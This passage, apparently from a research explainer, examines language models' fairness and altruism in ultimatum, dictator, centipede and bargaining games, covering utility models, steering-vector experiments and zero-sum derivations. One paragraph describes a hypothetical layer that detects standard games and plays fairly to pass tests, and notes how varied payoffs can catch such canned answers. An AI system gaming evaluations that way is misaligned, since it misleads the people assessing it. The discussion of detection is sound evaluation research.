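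There is also some evidence on models released in 2026. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) covers 2,700 simulated ultimatum games in which the researchers assigned the players beliefs such as "greedy", "fair" or "selfless". In a follow-up, they tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten games per condition. Selfless proposers were supposed to keep no more than 30% of the money, but the models didn't consistently do so. With one model, responders accepted as few as 30% of the offers from selfless proposers, while with the other three they nearly always accepted at least 80%.

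Ten games per condition is a small sample, and assigning beliefs to a model tests how well it plays a part more than what it does by default. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, after giving open models more or less selfish personalities in the ultimatum game. They interpret the resulting patterns as products of the prompt, not signs of real motives. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made very little difference.

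### Paying to punish unfairness

A responder who rejects a low offer may be reacting to its own poor treatment. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed that reason by making the player an observer. In each round, the observer saw one player divide 30 points with another. The splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10 in the divider's favour. The observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. This did not change the recipient's earnings.

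Liu and colleagues ran 60 rounds with each of 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated players, split equally among GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each simulated player had a persona copied from one of the people, including their age, gender and psychological test scores.

The models punished much more often than the people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models accepted 15–15 but punished 16–14 at a high rate, which stayed about the same up to 20–10.

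A concern for the players' payoffs doesn't easily explain this sudden jump in punishment. Punishing a 16–14 split leaves the divider with nothing and the recipient with 14, which widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14, lowers the total and makes the worst-off player worse off. Inequity aversion on the observer's own behalf doesn't easily explain it either. The observer has only 10 points, so it is nearly as far behind the divider after a 15–15 split, which the models tended to accept. The jump looks more like the result of a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

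The models also gave less weight than people did to the cost of punishing. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision from the unfairness of the split, the cost and the player's reported emotions, then calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Cost accounted for about 31% of the total for people and between 11 and 28% for the four models. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, but less sensitive than people.

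The points were worth a little real money to the human participants and nothing to the models, so it isn't clear that a model's willingness to spend 9 of its 10 points shows a strong commitment to fairness. Players normally rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt before deciding, and both people and models punished less when the researchers left out that step. For a model, writing a strongly negative rating may simply make a harsh decision a more likely continuation of the text, whether or not the model feels anything like anger.

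### Equality, efficiency or the worst-off

An even split of money fits several ideas of fairness. To tell these ideas apart, Hosseini and Khanna used goods that people value differently. They took ten problems from a 2007 experiment with human participants, designed some more, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. In most of the problems, the model divided goods among other people and got nothing itself, so those choices are evidence about fairness, not altruism.

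When the models did produce the most equal allocation, it was usually also envy-free, meaning that nobody preferred another person's share to their own. Claude produced envy-free allocations in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people, often by giving each person the item they valued most and, where necessary, throwing the rest away. Helping the worst-off was secondary and mattered mainly in choosing between allocations that were already envy-free.

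The results changed when the problem included money that could compensate whoever got the worse items. People often used the money to reduce inequality, but GPT-4o was the only model that did. The other three favoured efficiency over fairness. When Hosseini and Khanna didn't explicitly ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise the total value, whoever received it.

This makes it hard to say that these models prefer one kind of fairness, especially as GPT-4o and Claude chose differently when given a menu of options. In other problems, the model was one of those sharing the goods, and this changed every model's answers. The same change had no statistically significant effect on people's answers.

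## Whether the splits reveal a stable preference

Some of the models' splits are hard to explain by any preference about the players' payoffs. GPT-4, for example, gave more when the other player couldn't reject the split. Other models gave half almost every time, which is more consistent but could come from a fixed rule. We need to know whether a model's gift reflects a preference before using it to predict how the model will play other games.

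### Imaginary money and familiar games

Unlike a person, a model loses nothing by giving away 50 dollars, so a generous split may show only which answer sounds best.

The lack of stakes can't by itself explain the gifts, because a model with nothing to lose has no more reason to give than to keep. GPT-5 mini also played for imaginary dollars, and it offered just 7.5% on average in the ultimatum game. The lack of stakes does make these gifts poor evidence of how much a model would sacrifice. A better test would make giving use up something the model needs for a task, such as a limited number of web searches.

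Decades of papers and textbooks also describe the dictator and ultimatum games, so a model may recognise the game and repeat the usual answer. Chen and colleagues discuss a deliberate version of this problem, in which a company adds a layer that detects standard games and plays them fairly to pass a test. They propose varying the payoffs, wording and setting so widely that no one could prepare for every combination. Testers can then spot a canned answer because it stays the same when the payoffs change.

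GPT-4o's insensitivity to payoffs fits this description, and it held over 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, with six sets of payoffs for each game. GPT-4o's choices also had little connection with its predictions of what the other player would do. Telling it to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour modestly but didn't make it more sensitive to payoffs. GPT-4o may have memorised the games, but a general habit of cooperating would produce the same results.

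### Wording, personas and mistakes

Small changes in wording, such as "BTC" versus "Bitcoin" for Gemini, can greatly change how much a model gives. People are sensitive to wording too, as their low offers under Andersen's instructions suggest, so a model could have a preference and still show some sensitivity. But when the effect of wording is as large as the differences between models, it is hard to rank the models.

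Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 were much steadier, staying very close to an even split when Einwiller and colleagues changed the request, the amount and the unit. This consistency alone doesn't show that the models have a preference, because a program that always divides by two would be just as consistent.

Personas, which are roles assigned in the prompt, can have even larger effects than wording. A measured preference therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and may not hold under a different one. The model may still have a default preference, just as a lawyer who bargains hard for a client may be generous with her own money.

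Mistakes are a more awkward problem because they can look like generosity. A selfish dictator should give nothing, and it can't give less, so any mistake it makes counts as a gift. In a public goods game, a player that picks its contribution at random gives half its money on average. Mistakes can also hide generosity. A player that cares about the group may contribute little in a long game because it overlooks the benefits in later rounds.

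### Choosing from a menu and playing a game

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, dealt with mistakes by estimating them together with preferences. In simplified notation, their utility function is

U = m·[(1 − s)·x + s·y] − q·|x − y| + e·E

Here x is the model's own money, y is its partner's and E is an environmental outcome, such as the state of a shared resource. The weights m, q and e measure how much the model values money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means the model likes inequality. The share of the money weight that goes to the partner is s. If only money matters, the altruism weight a is s/(1 − s), so s = 0.5 corresponds to a = 1. Without the environment term, the formula is another form of Charness and Rabin's, with rho = s + q/m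 and sigma = s − q/m.

Abels and colleagues then allowed for five kinds of departure from perfect play. A model may choose inconsistently between actions, give less weight to later rounds, look only one round ahead, tend to repeat (or avoid) its last action, or sometimes pick at random. To represent inconsistent choice, they make the probability of an action proportional to exp(k·V), where V is the action's value in units of 10 tokens and k is the model's precision. At k = 0, every action is equally likely. At k = 20, an action that earns a selfish player one token more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen.

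The researchers searched for the combinations of preferences and errors that made the model's choices most probable. If a combination gives contributing four tokens a 30% probability, and the model contributes four, that choice multiplies the combination's score by 0.3. The method assumes that large errors are unlikely and adds them only where they are needed to explain the choices. But it can't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from errors, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge.

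They applied this to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three social dilemmas of one to five rounds. The first was a two-player public goods game. In the second, the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing some of the money they had kept if their joint contributions fell short of a threshold. In the third, the common-pool resource dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The partner followed a script disclosed in the prompt, so the model didn't have to guess the partner's moves. Each game had 500 random scenarios with different starting wealth, returns and scripts, so a memorised answer would be of little use.

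The same models also answered 15 sets of direct questions, choosing one option from a menu for each question. For example, they chose between two ways of dividing money with a passive recipient, or between money and cancelling carbon emission permits.

Without a persona, the menus and the games gave very different results. In the menus, all three models weighted the other person's money about as much as their own (s was about 0.5), but in all three games s was close to zero. The environmental weight was also high in the menus and lower in the games. The equality weight q was close to zero in both.

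The low equality weight is surprising because other models often split money evenly. A player with s = 0.5 and q = 0 is a linear altruist with a = 1, who has no reason to prefer an even split in a one-for-one dictator game. These three models may behave differently from the ones in the earlier dictator games, or their even splits may come from a rule that matters less when a menu offers many trade-offs.

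The menus might exaggerate altruism, or the games might hide it. Personas can help check this, because Abels and colleagues knew which preferences they had asked for. The table compares some of those instructions with the average estimates.

| Instruction | Estimate from menus | Estimate from games |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on partner's money (s = 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| All money weight on partner (s = 1) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
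| Only money matters (m = 1) | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Environment doesn't matter (e = 0) | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Both methods can detect selfishness and altruism when the prompt asks for them, so neither the 0.5 in the menus nor the near-zero value in the games looks like an artefact of the method. The environmental result is less certain. The menus gave the environment a weight of about 0.2 even when the persona was supposed to ignore it, which may account for part of the gap. The games were also inconsistent for a persona that cared only about the environment, with an estimated weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

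Different weights can lead to the same choices, so Abels and colleagues checked whether the menu estimates predicted how the models played. They used only the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves in all three games than their menu choices predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little. Partners did better in the other two games, but in those games even a selfish player gains by preventing a collective loss and by not overusing the resource.

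A model might be generous when choosing from a menu but selfish in a game because the games involve more competing aims at once. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of aims separately to test this. A partner with a disclosed script may also look like a program, and some models offer less to programs than to people. Each game and each persona had only one wording, so different instructions might shrink or widen the gap between menu and game.

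The estimates were more useful for predicting choices across games. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and error rates estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that had exactly the preferences in the persona's instructions. The transferred estimates usually predicted the chosen action at least as well, and were modestly worse in a few cases. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma worked best.

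This is good evidence of a pattern that carries over between games, but the test used models with personas, so it shows that instructed preferences carry over and is weaker evidence about defaults. For defaults, s was near zero in all three games, while the environmental weight varied between them. Because the error rates moved along with the preferences, some of the success may come from a model making similar mistakes in different games.

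### Social value orientation in the centipede game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) also compared menu choices with play. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Abels and Lenaerts worked on both, but the games and most of the models differ. Here the models played the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger part of a growing pot or passing.

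| Turn | Who chooses | If they take: A gets | If they take: B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

If B passes on turn 6, each player gets nothing in the zero-end version and half of the pot in the fair-end version. A selfish B takes on turn 6 in both versions. Expecting this, a selfish A takes 150 on turn 5 instead of ending up with 60. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so A takes 30 on turn 1 and leaves B with 10, even though both could have had far more by passing for a while.

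Saponara and colleagues tested eight models with their reasoning modes switched off. On most turns, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B almost always took the money. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from turn 3 onwards. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have made the later model less eager to please, though they have no direct evidence.

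Each model played the two versions of the game fairly similarly. This is a kind of stability, but it doesn't suggest a concern for fairness. People cooperate more when the game can end in an equal split, but most of the models hardly reacted to that possibility.

The menu test was social value orientation (SVO), a standard measure of how much someone values another person's payoff. It consists of six menus, each with nine ways of dividing points. If the chosen options average S points for oneself and O for the other person, the score is the angle

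arctan((O − 50)/(S − 50))

An average of 85 points for both oneself and the other person gives a score of 45 degrees, and an average of 85 for oneself and 50 for the other person gives 0 degrees. Scores between about 22 and 57 degrees count as cooperative, and scores between about −12 and 22 degrees count as individualistic.

The models' scores depended on how Saponara and colleagues asked. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose for itself and as prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. These are different questions, so the change doesn't necessarily show that its preference is unstable. The effect of option order is harder to reconcile with a stable preference. Listing the same nine options in reverse lowered the average scores of Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano and raised that of GPT-5.4. The scores also did not explain how the models played the centipede game by default.

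The researchers then assigned SVO scores to the models. They drew 56 profiles from people who had played the same game, and each prompt listed one person's six choices, gave the resulting score and told the model to act accordingly. Higher scores generally made the models pass more often, except on the last turn of the zero-end version, where passing leaves both players with nothing. There, the models with more prosocial profiles took slightly more often, which suggests that they were using the payoffs and had not just learned to associate "prosocial" with passing.

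The profiles also made the models play more like people. The average difference between a model's probability of taking and a human's fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end version and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end version. But in the zero-end version, a player who flipped a coin on every turn would have been closer to people than all but two of the models were.

A model can play like people without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely in the fair-end version, yet it had less than a 23% chance of passing a comprehension test on the rules. Saponara and colleagues conclude that SVO profiles are useful for simulating people whether or not the models have stable social preferences.

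### Looking inside Llama

Another approach is to look inside the model for something that functions as a preference. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that gave away 46.4% by default. They took the ten most probable tokens for the model's answer, kept the valid amounts and averaged them weighted by probability, instead of averaging over repeated games.

The first two prompts differed in one word, telling the model that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The average gift was 49.1% with the generous prompt and 22.1% with the selfish one. The default was already close to the generous persona, and even that persona gave only about half on average.

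Next, the researchers compared the model's internal state under the two prompts. Llama processes text in 32 layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the "selfish" list from the "generous" one shows how the two states differ, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder helps with this. It is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a small selection of "features", drawn from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible internal states, and it often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Zhang and colleagues scored each feature by how far the generous–selfish difference pointed in its direction:

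score = (state with "generous" − state with "selfish") · (feature's direction)

They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts with different sums, synonyms or wording, and kept features whose scores were large and had the same sign every time. This left 2,048 features, or 0.024% of the total, mostly in the middle layers.

These features might accompany generosity without causing it, so the researchers tested for causation with activation patching. The researchers gave the model the generous prompt but overwrote the selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. The average gift fell from 49.1% to 30.5%, about 70% of the way to the selfish result. Patching in the opposite direction made the selfish persona more generous.

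Zhang and colleagues identified 328 features that were relatively active on reasoning problems and 327 that were relatively active on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Patching the reasoning features lowered the gift by 10.3 percentage points and patching the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0, but patching both groups lowered it by 18.8. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, so the second group seems to matter mainly in combination with the first.

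The researchers also looked at which words each feature made more likely. Patching features linked to words for amounts and divisions, such as "zero", "half" and "split", changed the gifts substantially, while patching those linked to words for emotions, such as "guilt" or "happy", had almost no effect. These results fit a model choosing between ways to divide money better than one giving out of something like sympathy, though a list of associated words is only a rough guide to what a feature does.

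Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features in the two groups into a steering vector. They multiplied each feature's direction by the difference between its activations under the generous and selfish prompts, then added up the results within each layer. When they gave the model a neutral prompt, adding the vector to its internal state made an even split more likely, and subtracting it moved gifts towards zero.

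The same vector also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money to the other player. It sent 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Offers in the ultimatum game and contributions in a public goods game also moved in the expected directions. The model therefore uses some of the same internal machinery in the dictator game and these other games.

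Llama's default amounts are less consistent across the two games. Because the experimenter triples the money sent in the trust game, even a player who expected nothing back would send at least 25% if it were inequity-averse and gave half as a dictator, or at least half if it were an altruist with the logarithmic utility function and a = 1. Llama sent 16.4%. A vector can shift the amounts in both games in the same direction even if no single preference determined the defaults.

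The responder's minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game can help show whether the vector represents altruism or fairness. Making a responder more altruistic should lower its minimum or leave it near zero, whereas stronger inequity aversion should raise it. Zhang and colleagues describe the change in minimum offers as similar in direction to the changes in the other games, but do not give the averages. If so, the "generous" vector raised the minimum offer, which is evidence for fairness and against altruism.

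The vector might instead just pull answers towards 50. Changing the price of giving could help rule this out. When each dollar given becomes 4, a dictator who wants equal payoffs gives only 20 out of 100, while one who follows a fixed 50-50 rule still gives 50. Steering generally raised gifts at this price too, but only the size of the steered gifts would show whether the vector favours equal payoffs or just pulls answers towards 50.

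Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vector changed numerical answers in general by trying it on three short maths puzzles, and found almost no effect. But it could still change numerical answers when, as in dividing money, there is no correct answer that the model might be sure of. They also tried the vector on choices between safe and risky investments and between money now and money later, which involve no other player. The vector seems to have affected these choices too, because they relate the results to evidence that people's social, risk and time preferences are correlated. It may therefore reflect something broader than fairness, such as a willingness to part with money.

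### What "preference" can mean here

We can call a pattern in a model's choices a preference if it predicts the model's choices in new games, the same test Chen and colleagues set for a behavioural profile. It must also predict them better than simpler rules do. For example, GPT-4o's estimated dislike of being ahead should predict its contributions in a public goods game better than the rule "always cooperate".

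In this sense, a model can have different preferences under different prompts, and a preference can hold across some kinds of game but not others. The weights that Abels and colleagues estimated in games with personas come closest to passing the test. Weights from one-off divisions of money do worse. From the menu choices of Muse and Qwen, one would expect a fairly balanced outcome in a public goods game, but both models kept most of the gains for themselves.

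## What altruism and fairness would change in a zero-sum game

A model that gives away half of its money in the dictator game out of the simplest kind of altruism would still play matching pennies or chess as a selfish player would. Inequity aversion can change play because it can make a player prefer a draw to a win. Both results follow from the utility functions introduced earlier, not from experiments. They describe how a player with a given utility function would play, whether or not any language model has one.

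### Altruism

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who gets p leaves the other with −p. A linear altruist's utility is therefore

U = p + a·(−p) = (1 − a)·p

If a is below 1, this is the original payoff multiplied by a positive number. With a = 0.4, winning a dollar is worth 60 cents to the player and losing one is worth −60 cents. The player's preferences, including those between gambles, stay the same, and so do its best moves. If both players' weights are below 1, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

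If a equals 1, every outcome is worth zero and the player doesn't care who wins. If a is above 1, the player tries to lose. Two players like this would still be opponents, each trying to make the other win. But if one player's weight is above 1 and the other's is below 1, both want the same player to win.

Altruism has so little effect here because a player who helps the opponent loses exactly as much as the opponent gains, whereas in a social dilemma the helper loses less than others gain. In the public goods game described earlier, each dollar contributed costs the contributor 50 cents and gives the other three players $1.50 between them, so a linear altruist contributes everything if a is above 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always cooperates only if a is above 2/3. A player with a = 0.4 would therefore contribute everything in the public goods game, defect in the prisoner's dilemma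 if it expects the other player to cooperate, and play matching pennies exactly as a selfish player would.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reach the same result for matching pennies in a different way. They model altruism by adding k times the players' combined payoff to each player's own payoff. In matching pennies the combined payoff is always zero, so the game is the same for every k. Their k corresponds to an altruism weight of k/(1 + k), which is always below 1, so players in their model never try to lose.

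The derivation also works when the payoffs add up to a constant other than zero, as in a one-for-one dictator game with 100 dollars. The utility is then (1 − a)·x + 100·a. The constant 100·a doesn't affect any choice, so a player with a below 1 gives nothing. The kind of altruism that leaves competitive play unchanged therefore can't explain why a model gives away 46 dollars out of 100.

The altruist with the logarithmic utility function can explain such a gift, and in a zero-sum game it may behave differently. Suppose both players start with 100 dollars and bet against each other. If p is the amount won, the utility is

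U = log(100 + p) + a·log(100 − p)

With a = 1, this is highest when p is zero, so the player wants to break even. With a = 0.39, the player wants to win about 44 dollars and no more. When bets are about a dollar, a player with a = 0.39 plays almost exactly like a selfish player, because a dollar hardly changes what either side has.

The menu choices that Abels and colleagues studied correspond to a weight of about 1. If that weight carried over to a zero-sum game for money, the models would be nearly indifferent between winning and losing. If the near-zero weight from the social dilemmas carried over instead, they would play to win.

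### More than two players

The result also holds with several players if the altruist gives all the others the same weight, a. The payoffs still add up to zero, so if the altruist gets p, the others together get −p, and the altruist's utility is still (1 − a)·p.

Altruism can change a player's choice in a zero-sum game if she cares about some opponents more than others. Suppose Ann can win either 10 points from Bob or 8 from Carol. If she is selfish, she takes the 10 from Bob. If she gives both opponents' losses a weight of 0.5, taking from Bob is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her and taking from Carol is worth 8 − 4 = 4, so she still takes from Bob. But if she gives Bob's losses a weight of 0.5 and Carol's none, taking from Carol is worth the full 8, so she takes from Carol instead.

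DeepSeek-R1 offered more to people than to other AIs in the ultimatum game. If it did so because it cares more about people, it might target the AI in a poker game against one person and one other AI. If it only expected people to reject low offers, it would have no reason to target the AI.

### Wins, losses and draws

Inequity aversion depends on the gap between the players' payoffs, which is large in a contest. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of zero-sum game. In a "win or lose" game, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. A "chess-like" game also allows a draw, in which both get 0.

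The winner is 2 points ahead and the loser is 2 points behind, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives these utilities:

- win: 1 − 2·beta
- draw: 0
- loss: −1 − 2·alpha

In a win-or-lose game, a concern for fairness doesn't change what a player tries to do. The player prefers winning to losing whenever beta is below 1 + alpha, which is always true under Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that beta is below 1. Since there are only two possible outcomes, the player maximizes the chance of winning, as a selfish player does.

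In a chess-like game, a player with a beta above 1/2 prefers a draw to a win, because the utility of winning is negative. It still prefers winning to losing, so it would agree to a draw in a winning position but play to win if a draw were no longer possible.

A smaller beta also affects play, because it makes winning less attractive while alpha makes losing worse. Suppose a player can either take a sure draw or play on, with a probability P of winning and no further chance of a draw. Playing on is better if

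P·(1 − 2·beta) − (1 − P)·(1 + 2·alpha) > 0

For beta below 1/2, this means that P must be above

(1 + 2·alpha)/(2 + 2·alpha − 2·beta)

With alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.25, a win is worth 0.5 and a loss is worth −2, so the player gives up a sure draw only if its chance of winning is above 80%, compared with 50% for a selfish player.

| Player | Win | Loss | Chance of winning needed to refuse a draw |
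|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| alpha = 0.5, beta = 0.25 | 0.5 | −2 | 80% |
| alpha = 1, beta = 0.25 | 0.5 | −3 | 86% |
| alpha = 0.5, beta = 0.6 | −0.2 | −2 | Never refuses |
| Social-welfare (rho = 0.6, sigma = 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.8 | Never refuses |
| Likes being ahead (alpha = 0, beta = −0.5) | 2 | −1 | 33% |

The values in the second row are not extreme. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt use to fit the experimental results, 30% of people have an alpha of 0.5 and 30% have a beta of 0.25. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha and 0.2 to 0.3 for beta. These estimates put the threshold between about 79% and 88%.

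Fehr and Schmidt exclude the player in the last row, who likes being ahead, from their model. They believe such people exist but expect them to have almost no effect on the results of the experiments they discuss. In a contest with draws, such a player, unlike a selfish one, would gamble on a win even when it was more likely to lose.

The same utilities also affect moves when nobody offers a draw. For the player with alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.25, a loss counts four times as much as a win. Suppose a bold plan wins 50% of the time and loses 30%, while a cautious plan wins 20% and loses 10%. The remaining games are draws. A selfish player prefers the bold plan, which earns 0.2 points on average instead of 0.1. The inequity-averse player values the bold plan at −0.35 and the cautious one at −0.1, so it chooses the cautious plan.

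Whether a game has draws can also depend on how the player keeps score. One round of matching pennies always has a winner, but two rounds can end in a draw. After winning the first round, a player with a beta above 1/2 tries to lose the second if it cares about the final total, but tries to win it if it judges each round separately.

### A shared interest in draws

The points in a chess-like game always add up to zero, but the players' utilities may not. If both players have alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.25, a decisive result gives the winner 0.5 and the loser −2, for a total of −1.5, while a draw gives a total of 0.

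This alone doesn't show that their interests overlap, because utilities can be rescaled. A theorem in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) provides a better test. Provided that players can mix their strategies, two players have exactly opposed preferences if and only if

u2 = −c·u1 + d

for some constants c and d, with c above zero. For the two inequity-averse players, the draw requires d to be 0. A win for the first player then requires c to be 4, and a win for the second requires it to be 1/4. No single value works, so the game is no longer zero-sum in utilities. Two linear altruists with weights below 1 pass the test, because each player's utility is just a rescaled payoff.

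Both players can therefore gain from the same agreement. If they are evenly matched and the game will have a winner, each expects a utility of (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75, so both would rather agree to a draw. Both would still prefer a draw if one of them had a 75% chance of winning. Two selfish players could agree to a draw only at exactly even odds, and neither would gain by it.

Agreement isn't guaranteed, though. Suppose each player can play safe or attack, and the game is a draw if both play safe but a 50–50 fight if anyone attacks. Both playing safe is a Nash equilibrium, since attacking would lower a player's utility from 0 to −0.75. Both attacking is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to safe play alone can't stop the fight. The first equilibrium is better for both players, which couldn't happen in a true zero-sum game, where every equilibrium gives a player the same average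 payoff. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

Fehr and Schmidt find a similar pattern in markets where several proposers compete to offer a responder a share of the same sum, and the responder can accept only the highest offer. Even very inequity-averse proposers outbid each other until the responder gets everything. Some inequality is unavoidable, so each proposer does better by turning part of it to its own advantage. In experiments in four countries with nine competing proposers, offers rose to the whole sum after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt predict that fairness would matter again if the successful proposer could withdraw its offer, because a single player could then make everyone equal. The possibility of a draw similarly makes fairness matter in a contest, especially if one player can force the draw.

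### Deal or No Deal

Researchers can also vary how competitive a game is while keeping its other rules the same. Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced a suitable game in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) and collected a large set of negotiations between people playing it.

Two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player has its own point values for the objects and doesn't know the other's. Every type of object is worth something to at least one player. Neither player can score more than 10, and the values make it impossible for both to score 10 in the same game. The players discuss the division in messages, then each submits a private proposal listing the objects it wants. If the two proposals together account for exactly the objects available, each player gets the points for its share. Otherwise, both get zero.

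In the original version, each player's reward is simply the value of its own objects. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, changed the rewards so that they could train models on cooperative and competitive versions of the game. If X is the value of player 1's objects to player 1, and Y is the value of player 2's objects to player 2, the rewards are

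R1 = X + lambda·Y and R2 = Y + lambda·X

Lambda ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, the game is the original bargaining game. At 1, both players aim for the largest combined total. At −1, each player's reward is its lead over the other, so the game is zero-sum.

Here is a made-up example with two books, one hat and three balls. Player 1 values each book at 1 point, the hat at 5 and each ball at 1. Player 2 values each book at 3 points, the hat at 1 and each ball at 1. The last three columns show the rewards of players 1 and 2.

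| Player 1 gets | X, Y | lambda = 0 | lambda = 1 | lambda = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and balls | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 14, 14 | 2, −2 |
| Hat, balls and one book | 9, 3 | 9, 3 | 12, 12 | 6, −6 |
| Hat only | 5, 9 | 5, 9 | 14, 14 | −4, 4 |
| No deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When lambda is 0 or 1, any of these deals is better for both players than no deal. When lambda is −1, any deal that helps one player hurts the other, who would do better to refuse. Fully informed selfish players would therefore agree only to deals where X equals Y, which are no better for them than no deal.

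An altruistic player could care about the other player's reward or about the value of the other player's objects, and the difference is important. Suppose player 1 cares about player 2's reward with weight a. Its utility is

R1 + a·R2 = (1 + a·lambda)·X + (lambda + a)·Y

Dividing by 1 + a·lambda, which is positive if a is below 1, shows that player 1 acts as if lambda were

(lambda + a)/(1 + a·lambda)

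In the original game, where lambda is 0, this equals a, so altruism makes the player more cooperative. At lambda = −1, it equals (a − 1)/(1 − a), which is still −1, so the altruist is just as competitive as before. The same is true in any other two-player zero-sum game.

If player 1 instead cares about the value of player 2's objects, its utility is

R1 + a·Y = X + (lambda + a)·Y

The effective lambda is lambda + a. At lambda = −1 and a = 0.4, it rises to −0.6, which makes the game less competitive. If both players care about each other's objects in this way, the first deal in the table is worth 8 − 0.6·6 = 4.4 to player 1 and 6 − 0.6·8 = 1.2 to player 2. Both would accept this deal, which player 2 would have refused under strict competition. With a = 1, the strictly competitive game becomes the original bargaining game again.

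The result for linear altruism therefore holds only if the zero-sum payoffs include everything the altruist cares about. A chess player who wants the opponent to enjoy the game may play differently even though the points still add up to zero. Similarly, a language model's instructions might define its reward as its lead over the other player, while training has made the model favor outcomes in which the other player gets useful things.

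Inequity aversion also matters in the strictly competitive version, because either player can force the equivalent of a draw by refusing a deal, which leaves both with zero. A player that compares rewards and has a beta above 1/2 would refuse a deal that put it ahead.

### Would models that split evenly play for draws?

In the linear version of inequity aversion, an even split in the dictator game implies a beta of at least 1/2. If that preference carried over to contests, the models should look for draws even when they are winning.

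Several estimates are consistent with this. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most models favoured equal splits in games like the dictator game, and estimated that they were more averse to inequity than people usually are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports a higher beta but a lower alpha for models than for people, based on 56 versions of the ultimatum game. Chen and colleagues estimated a beta of 0.67 for GPT-4o, which would make a win worth −0.34 to it, and an alpha of 0.18, which would make a loss worth −1.36.

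Fear of rejection may inflate the estimates from ultimatum games. The even splits in dictator games could come from a rule for dividing things, which would not apply in chess because there is nothing to divide. Cook and colleagues made models more selfish by hiding the social context of the choice. A chess prompt that describes only a board and a list of legal moves may have much the same effect.

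A more basic objection is that a contest can be fair whoever wins. Fehr and Schmidt's formula treats equal outcomes as fair, but they present this as an assumption suited to laboratory experiments, where people arrive as equals and get their roles at random. They expect the standard of fairness to depend on the social context. A chess player could reasonably think that fairness requires both sides to follow the same rules, and that a win under those rules is deserved. Inequity aversion would then give the player no reason to avoid winning.

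The way people play supports this objection. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40% of people have a beta of 0.6. Applied directly to chess, this implies that they would rather draw than win, which seems very unlikely. If a high beta doesn't make people avoid winning, there is little reason to assume that it would make a model do so.

But the objection works only for some ideas of a fair contest. If fairness means equal chances, the formula should use expected payoffs. A player who is 70% likely to win has an expected payoff of 0.4 and its opponent −0.4, so the stronger player's utility is 0.4 − 0.8·beta. With a beta above 1/2, it would want to give up some of its advantage. Golfers do something like this when they use handicaps. Blount's experiment with randomly generated offers also suggests that a random procedure doesn't fully satisfy people's sense of fairness.

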